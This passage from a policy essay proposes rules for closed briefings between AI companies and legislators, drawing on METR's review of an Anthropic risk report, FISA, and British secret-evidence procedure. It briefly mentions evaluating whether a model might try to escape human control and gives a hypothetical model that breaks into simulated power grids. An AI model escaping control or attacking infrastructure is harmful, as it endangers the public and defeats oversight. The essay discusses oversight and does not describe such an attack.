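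Reviewers also catch mistakes. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report cited a survey of how its employees used a model, and METR (2026) found that the company had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were crude. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, but agreed with the conclusion based on other evidence, including METR's own tests. Anthropic planned to revise the public report in response.

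Even so, this does not settle whether a particular removal was justified. METR explained in an updated version of its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not assessed whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence. METR usually assesses whether the conclusion still holds once someone has read the missing text, so the company can pass review while withholding more than it needs to.

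A reviewer such as METR could report, without revealing any secrets, whether the company's stated reason for removing each passage fits the contents, and whether a shorter removal would have protected the secret equally well. The company could also publish a hash of the full text, as Anthropic does for unfixed software flaws, to show later that nobody has altered it.

### Access by invitation

METR could do all this only because Anthropic gave it access. According to Brinsa, the company could decline individual requests for information, and METR neither asked for nor received access to run the unreleased models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing. A company that chooses its reviewers can avoid those it expects to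 be most critical, and outsiders have no way to tell whether it has.

Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*) cites METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would often have to withdraw from an audit. The October and November findings were both less favorable than Anthropic's public account, which counts somewhat against the suspicion that METR goes easy on the company, but they can't show what a reviewer with no ties would have found.

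Anthropic has since made the arrangement firmer, announcing on October 15 that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious people or is commercially sensitive, so the company lets evaluators see it and publish their reasoned conclusions. It adds that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. The Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) says that six METR staff have the new access and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analyses they publish. Losing the veto matters less if the company can still remove the evidence, as it did in November.

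### A parliamentary committee asks for the full text

On November 27, 2026, Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, asked Anthropic for the METR report without redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the redacted material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and that the company would not give it to the committee in any form. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

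Byrne replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) argued that a company can keep commercial secrets out of print and still show them in confidence to a committee that has a duty to scrutinize the company. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by December 11.

Byrne's argument is strong because it separates publishing the evidence from lending it to a committee, which White's letter treats as one question. Publishing the evidence would give it to every rival, while lending it would give it only to a few legislators and their staff. Anthropic had already accepted that some outsiders could read the evidence safely when it showed it to METR. The company could reply that METR's staff are bound by agreements and politicians are not. Parliamentary privilege also protects British legislators from being sued for what they say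 in the chamber, so Anthropic would have no remedy if one of them read the figures aloud there. These risks would justify strict conditions, such as letting members read the report in a secure room without copying it, but they are a weaker reason to refuse altogether.

The committee can formally demand documents, but the House of Commons rarely punishes anyone who refuses. Mowshowitz recommends that the US Congress subpoena the full report. It is not clear that the California or New York law could be used to obtain it, because Anthropic was not publishing the evidence to comply with either. METR wrote the report under a contract with Anthropic that governed what the report could contain.

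### Findings that nobody has to act on

METR can publish what it finds but cannot make Anthropic change anything. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September to embed outside evaluators, he compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges answers that Anthropic could take back any authority METR has. Bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a practice, and the bank cannot end their access over a report it dislikes.

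Even if METR had such powers, its findings would be hard to enforce because the field has few agreed standards. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for an auditor to prove wrong. Scientists could develop such methods if they could argue over the evidence in public, but they have nothing to test if they see only a trusted reviewer's verdict. Even a careful reviewer cannot remove this drawback of two-version reports, and it grows when the public version omits most of the evidence.

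Illinois will give its auditors' findings more force. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the software distributor Carahsoft. But the auditor will mainly check whether a developer has followed the safety framework it wrote for itself, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

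## Rules that keep a closed meeting accountable

METR reads Anthropic's secrets on terms that Anthropic can change, but a congressional committee writes its own rules, so it can attach conditions to a closed meeting before the meeting starts. Courts, regulators and other legislatures have tried most of the useful conditions, and people have found ways around nearly all of them.

### A vote and a written reason

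A public vote stops a chair from quietly closing a meeting to spare a company embarrassment, because voters can see which members agreed. Congress requires a public vote before a committee closes a hearing, but members can comply by citing a permitted ground, such as national security, without explaining how it applies.

Federal agencies run by boards face a stricter rule. Under the Government in the Sunshine Act of 1976, within a day of voting to close a meeting, an agency such as the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must publish each member's vote, a full written explanation, and a list of everyone it expects to attend, with their employers. Its top lawyer must certify that the law permits the closure, and anyone who doubts this can sue. A congressional committee under the same rule might have to write that witnesses will describe flaws in software that utilities still use, and readers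 of the transcript could later check whether they did.

Commissioners avoid the act by never gathering in numbers large enough to make a decision. Instead, they talk in pairs, send aides to negotiate, or vote on paper. Congressional committees can avoid their rules more easily by calling an event a briefing, which they can close without a vote. They could prevent this by requiring a recorded vote to close any session where a company or agency presents evidence about a bill, whatever the session is called, or at least a published order signed by both the chair and the senior minority member.

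### Who came and what they discussed

A published list of participants and subjects keeps a meeting from becoming a deep secret. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires such lists from panels of outsiders who advise the president or an agency. These panels must normally announce meetings 15 days ahead, and an official must give written reasons for closing one. Their minutes must record who attended and what they discussed and concluded. The act does not cover Congress.

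The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, began its work behind closed doors in 2019. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, sued, and in June 2020 a federal judge ruled that the commission had to follow the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The commission then held public meetings. Its proposal for $32 billion a year in AI research reappeared in Senator Schumer's 2024 roadmap.

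Officials can avoid the act by keeping outsiders off a group's formal membership. In 2005 a federal appeals court held that the act did not cover Vice President Cheney's energy task force, because the industry representatives who took part had no vote or veto. The act also does not apply when officials ask people for individual opinions instead of group advice, so it probably would not cover the August 2026 meeting where companies saw the AI testing framework. Visitor lists miss meetings held elsewhere. In 2010 the *New York Times* reported that Obama administration officials had met lobbyists hundreds of times at coffee shops near the White House. A rule for Congress should therefore cover meetings about committee business wherever they take place.

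Under the House Intelligence Committee's rules, a witness can ask the committee to withhold their name from the public, though the chair may override the request. Anonymity makes sense for an undercover officer or an engineer who fears dismissal, but not for a company's chief executive. Even when it withholds a name, the committee can disclose the person's organization and role.

### No policy requests behind closed doors

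A committee could forbid policy requests in closed sessions and publish any bill text that a company proposes, to keep people from using a warning about a dangerous model to lobby.

Legislatures have little experience with this rule, but the FCC has a milder version. People may lobby commissioners privately on most pending rules if they file a public notice, usually within two business days, summarizing what they argued. If the argument relies on confidential data, they file the full notice with the agency and a redacted version for the public. In 2011 the FCC began requiring a notice of every such meeting, naming everyone present. Companies can still write summaries with little detail, but rivals and consumer groups can often read the argument and reply before the commission votes.

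In a closed session on AI, a company could describe a flaw, its likely damage and the cost of fixing it. If a member asked what Congress should do, the company would answer in a public letter within two days. The committee would also post any bill text the company gave to members or their aides, inside or outside the session. Under this rule, the public could have read Anthropic's draft bill before it leaked.

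Lawyers would examine the rule closely because the Constitution protects the right to petition Congress. The ban on requests would still let a company ask for anything in public. The duty to disclose bill text resembles the lobbying disclosure rules that the Supreme Court upheld in *United States v. Harriss* (1954).

The ban works against open requests, but a company can still imply a request by choosing which facts to present. It can also send its text through a trade association or persuade a friendly member to present the text as the member's own. A committee needs an independent expert to notice a slanted selection of facts.

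### A summary by a deadline

Legislators who know a secret often can't explain their votes, as Senator Wyden found in 2011. An unclassified summary gives them something to cite and outsiders something to check. A deadline stops officials from promising a summary and never producing it.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court approves government surveillance in secret, but officials must publish its significant opinions, with secrets removed, within 180 days. In 2025 they published a March 18 opinion on September 12, two days before the deadline. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says its reviewers also check that nobody is using redactions to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment.

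The Trump administration missed the declassification deadline the next year. On March 17, 2026, the court issued an opinion on Section 702, a law that lets agencies collect foreigners' communications abroad and also sweeps in messages from Americans. According to *Trump Administration Ignores Statutory Deadline to Declassify FISA Court Opinion* (Baratta, 2026), the judge found serious problems with the tools agencies use to filter searches of this material. Congress was then debating whether to renew the law.

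The leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee, one from each party, wrote that they expected the classified surveillance opinion to be released within 15 days, so that it could inform the debate over FISA Section 702. *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, from Senator Ron Wyden's office, reproduces their letter. The administration refused. On June 3, Wyden (2026) told colleagues that a classified letter describing the court's findings was available in the Senate's security office, where senators and their cleared staff could read it before voting.

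Section 702 lapsed on June 12 with the opinion still unpublished, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* describes. The 180 days ran out on September 13, and the opinion was still secret when Baratta wrote eleven days later. EPIC has since sued for the opinion, arguing that the court's order is the program's only legal basis.

Even an on-time release in September would have come three months after the law lapsed. Officials also faced no penalty for missing the date. A committee could fix both problems by barring its members from voting on a bill that relied on a closed briefing until the summary had been public for a week. A majority could waive the rule, but only in public.

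Without a deadline for government review, a committee's report can come out too late to inform voters, as happened in the United Kingdom. The law sets no time limit for the prime minister's review of reports by the Intelligence and Security Committee, though the committee must disclose whether it has left anything out. The committee sent the prime minister a report on Russian interference in October 2019. The government did not clear it before the December election, so voters, who knew the report existed, could not read it before voting. The committee did not publish it until July 2020.

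Summaries also take time because officials write the secret version first and then argue over each sentence. Intelligence agencies sometimes avoid this by writing a shareable version of a report below a "tearline" that separates it from the secret part. A developer could likewise submit an unclassified page with its slides. The committee would then start from a text the developer had already agreed was safe to publish, and add the facts the developer had left out.

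### Opening the full record

People who wanted a meeting closed may write a misleading summary of it. They have less reason to if they know readers will eventually compare the summary with a transcript.

According to the Congressional Research Service, the House may open transcripts of its secret floor sessions after 30 years, unless the clerk objects. Senate transcripts stay sealed until senators vote to release them. The official who classifies a document sets a release date up to 25 years ahead. If nobody sets a date, the default is ten years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Declassifying Intelligence of Public Interest* (2025). Officials can keep some material classified for longer.

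In 2003 the Senate published about 4,000 pages of closed hearings that Senator Joseph McCarthy had held fifty years earlier in the search for communists in government. Donald Ritchie, the Senate's associate historian, who edited the transcripts, concluded that McCarthy had used the closed hearings as auditions for public ones. Witnesses who defended themselves well tended not to appear in public. The release corrected the historical record, but McCarthy had died in 1957, so it came too late to hold him accountable.

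For most AI briefings, two years would be a reasonable delay before publishing a transcript. By then defenders should have fixed most of the flaws, newer models will have overtaken the one under discussion, and many of the members will be seeking reelection. The drawback is less candor, since newcomers at the Federal Reserve asked fewer questions once they knew that transcripts would come out, even after five years. A committee can limit this effect by recording the company's presentation and answers separately from the discussion members hold after the company leaves. That discussion could stay closed for longer, since readers need only the company's part to check the company.

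The easiest way to defeat a release date is to keep no transcript, and most briefings are held without one. Agencies can also claim that old facts are still sensitive, sometimes with little reason. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities* records that its report for 2024 first came out without the number of Section 702 certifications, because the executive branch considered the number classified. By June 2025 the executive branch had changed its mind, and the courts published the number. A committee that wants to keep something secret past its release date should have to vote again in public.

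### Votes to release a secret

The intelligence committees can vote to publish information that the executive branch refuses to declassify if they first decide that disclosure would serve the public interest. If the executive branch supplied the information and wants it kept secret, the committee must notify the president, who has five days to object personally and in writing. In the Senate, the committee must first consult both party leaders.

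After an objection, the House committee can ask the full House to decide. In the Senate, the committee or the two party leaders acting together can refer the question to the full chamber. Senators would then debate in closed session and vote in the open, without revealing what they were voting on. Nobody has to refer the question, however, as Point of Order's *A Closer Look at the Senate’s Procedures for Releasing Classified Information* (2014) points out, so the committee can also drop it.

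Congress has hardly ever used these powers. The Senate adopted its procedure in 1976. The Anchorage Daily News (2013) reported that the committee had never used it, even though some members wanted to warn the public about the collection of telephone records. As of 2014, the full Senate had apparently never voted under it either. That year the committee asked the president to declassify its summary report on the CIA's interrogation program instead of forcing a release, and negotiations over redactions took eight months.

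The House committee first used its procedure successfully in January 2018, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2018), a group that campaigns against excessive secrecy. The Republican majority voted to release its own classified memo criticizing the FBI's investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, and voted against releasing the Democrats' reply. President Trump approved the Republican memo's release. The committee voted a week later to release the Democratic memo, but the president sent it back for changes. It came out about three weeks after the Republican memo, and until then the public had only one side of the dispute.

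The executive's objection covers only classified information that it supplied. If an AI company gave the House Intelligence Committee unclassified test results, a majority could publish them without consulting the president. This power could discourage a company from exaggerating in private, but it could also keep the company from appearing at all. A fair rule would let the majority release a company's evidence only with the minority's views and the company's response.

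### Both parties in the room

A committee could cancel any official briefing if it had not invited both parties on equal terms. This rule would have stopped a session like the Defense Department's Republican-only briefing on boat strikes in October 2025.

Minority members of Congress already have some useful powers. Any senator can force the chamber into closed session if one colleague seconds the motion. Democrats did so without notice on November 1, 2005, to protest a stalled inquiry into how the administration had used intelligence on Iraq. That day, Senate leaders agreed to appoint six senators, three from each party, to report on the inquiry's progress. In the House, minority members can call their own witnesses on at least one day of a committee's hearing, but neither this nor the Senate power helps with a private briefing.

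The British committee has nine members from several parties, and the prime minister must consult the leader of the opposition before nominating them. In July 2020 the government expected the committee to choose Chris Grayling, a former minister, as chair. The committee instead chose another Conservative, Julian Lewis, with the votes of its opposition members. The Conservatives expelled Lewis from their parliamentary group, and the committee published the Russia report six days after the vote.

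Even with balanced membership, the committee could not get all the evidence it needed. In 2018 it ended an inquiry into the mistreatment of detainees early because the government would not let it question the intelligence officers it wanted to hear from. Officials can also let both parties attend but restrict them so heavily that attendance is nearly useless. Since 2024, leaders of both parties and the heads of certain committees have had the right to attend the US surveillance court. The Justice Department's rules for these visits forbid taking notes and limit what observers can discuss with colleagues. The Republican chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee and its senior Democrat jointly objected to the rules in November 2025.

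### Someone who argues back

The surveillance court also hears from advocates who can argue against the government. Until 2015, it normally heard only from the government. Congress then required it to appoint an amicus curiae, or "friend of the court", when a case raised a new or significant legal question, unless the court found this inappropriate. The judges choose these advocates from a panel of at least five people eligible for security clearances. Many are lawyers who can argue for privacy and civil liberties, and others can explain technology. Since April 2024, the court must also normally appoint an advocate for its yearly review of Section 702.

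The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, found that the court had appointed advocates in every such review from the 2024 change through 2025. Its staff wrote that the court and the government had often accepted the advocates' arguments. In 2025, for example, advocates warned that a new program would expose more information about Americans when officials vetted foreign travelers. The court addressed the concern in its ruling, and the government limited how agencies could share the information. The board's staff did not measure how often advocates changed an outcome. President Trump had also removed the board's three Democratic members in January 2025.

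Advocates take part in only a small share of the court's work. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counted seven appointments of five people in 2024, when the court received 352 applications apart from the Section 702 reviews. The court modified or partly denied 87 applications and certifications and rejected none outright. Routine applications can contain serious mistakes. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's 2016 campaign. No advocate had opposed those applications. A committee should therefore use its independent expert even for briefings that seem routine, because nobody may notice what is unusual until the expert has looked.

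When the British government relies on secret evidence in court, for instance to deport someone as a security risk, the judge can hold a closed hearing that the person and their own lawyers cannot attend. A security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate attends on the person's behalf. The advocate may talk with the person beforehand, but normally cannot discuss the case with them after reading the secret evidence. If the person is accused of meeting a terrorist in Cairo, the advocate then usually can't ask whether they were somewhere else that day.

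In 2009 Britain's highest court ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders, which restricted their movements, must at least learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates useful instructions. An expert on an AI model would need similar help. For example, an engineer who has seen a flaw may have to ask the utility whether the affected software is connected to the internet. The committee could let the expert send such questions through its staff, who would remove anything that revealed the flaw.

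The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires each panel's members to be "fairly balanced" in their points of view. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had broken this rule because all its members came from law enforcement. The judge let the commission publish its report, but only with a notice explaining the violation. The rule covers members but not the speakers they invite, so it did not settle Michael Osterholm's complaint that the bird flu board's agenda was one-sided.

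For an AI briefing, the committee should choose the expert from a standing panel whose members already have clearances, because clearing someone for a particular meeting takes too long. The minority should be able to name one person on the panel. Panel members should have to disclose investments in AI companies and recent work for them. A company could reasonably object to one expert because of a tie to a competitor, but it should not be able to reject the whole panel.

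### Protected channels for whistleblowers

Even a good expert can miss something that the company's own engineers know. An engineer might know that colleagues rehearsed a demonstration fifty times or dropped a test that the model failed. Whistleblower laws can protect employees who report such things, depending on whom they tell and whether the company has broken a law.

Employees of US intelligence agencies can take a complaint to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. An oversight subcommittee of the House Intelligence Committee receives such complaints. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, on the Justice Department's advice, withheld a credible complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The committees could demand it only because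 the inspector general told them it existed, without revealing its contents. The administration handed it over about two weeks after his notice.

These procedures do not cover ordinary employees of AI companies. A 2016 federal law lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, and much of what worries AI engineers is legal. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 to fill this gap. It would protect people who report a serious danger from AI even if no law forbids it, and would bar companies from waiving that protection by contract. Employees who suffered retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and later sue. The bill did not pass in 2025, and in September 2026 the House speaker was still offering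 AI executives no legislation.

California's SB 53 goes further. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. A salesperson who learned of the same danger would not be protected, and the law does not list legislators among the recipients. In the European Union, the general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and the Commission's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since late 2025.

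Without a new law, a committee can publish the name and encrypted contact details of an aide who takes reports about AI, and print them on the notice of every closed briefing. It can also ask the company to confirm in writing that no employment or severance agreement forbids staff to speak to the committee. Congress cannot fully protect someone from being fired, but a company that retaliated after signing such a letter would have to explain itself to the members who regulate it.

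### One briefing, from notice to transcript

Suppose the developer whose model broke into 14 of 20 simulated power networks asks to brief the House Homeland Security Committee before releasing the model, and the committee voluntarily follows these rules.

| When | What the committee does | What it publishes | Cost to security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days before | Announces the briefing and collects the company's policy requests | Subject, speakers' organizations, the requests, the whistleblower contact | None |
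| 10 days before | Has its engineer and an outside expert rerun part of the test | That a rerun is under way | Two more people learn the flaws |
| The day itself | Votes in the open, then meets with both parties and a recorder | Each vote and the written reason | Slightly more if more people attend |
| 2 days after | Collects written answers to policy questions | The answers and the attendance list | None, if sensitive staff appear by role |
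| Within 30 days | Agrees on a summary | Overall results and the expert's disagreements | Small |
| 2 years after | Reviews the transcript | Everything that is no longer dangerous | Some |

Ten days before the briefing, the committee's engineer picks five of the twenty networks and runs the model on them without the company's staff. The model breaks into three. The outside expert reads the logs of the original test and finds that in four of the 14 successes, the company's testers had given the model an employee's password. Real attackers often steal passwords, so the result still matters. But utilities can defend against such attacks by requiring a second proof of identity, and the company had left this out of its slides.

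On the day of the briefing, members vote in open session to close it because the company will describe flaws in software that utilities still use. Two members vote no and explain why. In the closed session, the company presents its results and the expert explains the passwords. When a member asks whether Congress should override state AI laws, the chair stops the company from replying. The company's answer appears on the committee's website two days later, where a state senator reads it and disagrees.

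The summary comes out on day 26 and reports the 14 successes, the four passwords, the number of flaws the company is withholding and the date by which it expects repairs. The company would prefer to leave out the passwords, but the committee refuses because attackers already know that stolen passwords are useful.

Publishing the vote, the written reason, the list of organizations and the company's requests would not help anyone attack a power network. The main exception is a danger so unexpected that naming the subject would prompt people to look for it. In that case, the committee could announce a briefing on "AI and critical infrastructure" and give the precise subject later. Two weeks' notice would also be too slow if attackers were already using a flaw. The chair should be able to hold an emergency briefing at once and publish the notice, the reasons and a recorded vote within two days.

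Admitting the expert adds little to the risk of a leak when many people are already in the room. If each listener independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a secret, a briefing for 40 members and aides has about a 33 percent chance of a leak, and adding the expert raises it to about 34 percent. The committee can reduce the risk far more by showing the details of the flaws only to its engineer and the expert than by excluding the expert, since members need to know only how many flaws there are and how serious they are.

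The transcript is the largest remaining risk, because someone could combine an old answer with newer facts. Two years later, the engineer and the expert check each passage against the list of repaired flaws. They find that a few small utilities still run the old software, and recommend keeping three pages closed. The committee votes in public to withhold those pages for another year and releases the rest, marking where pages are missing.
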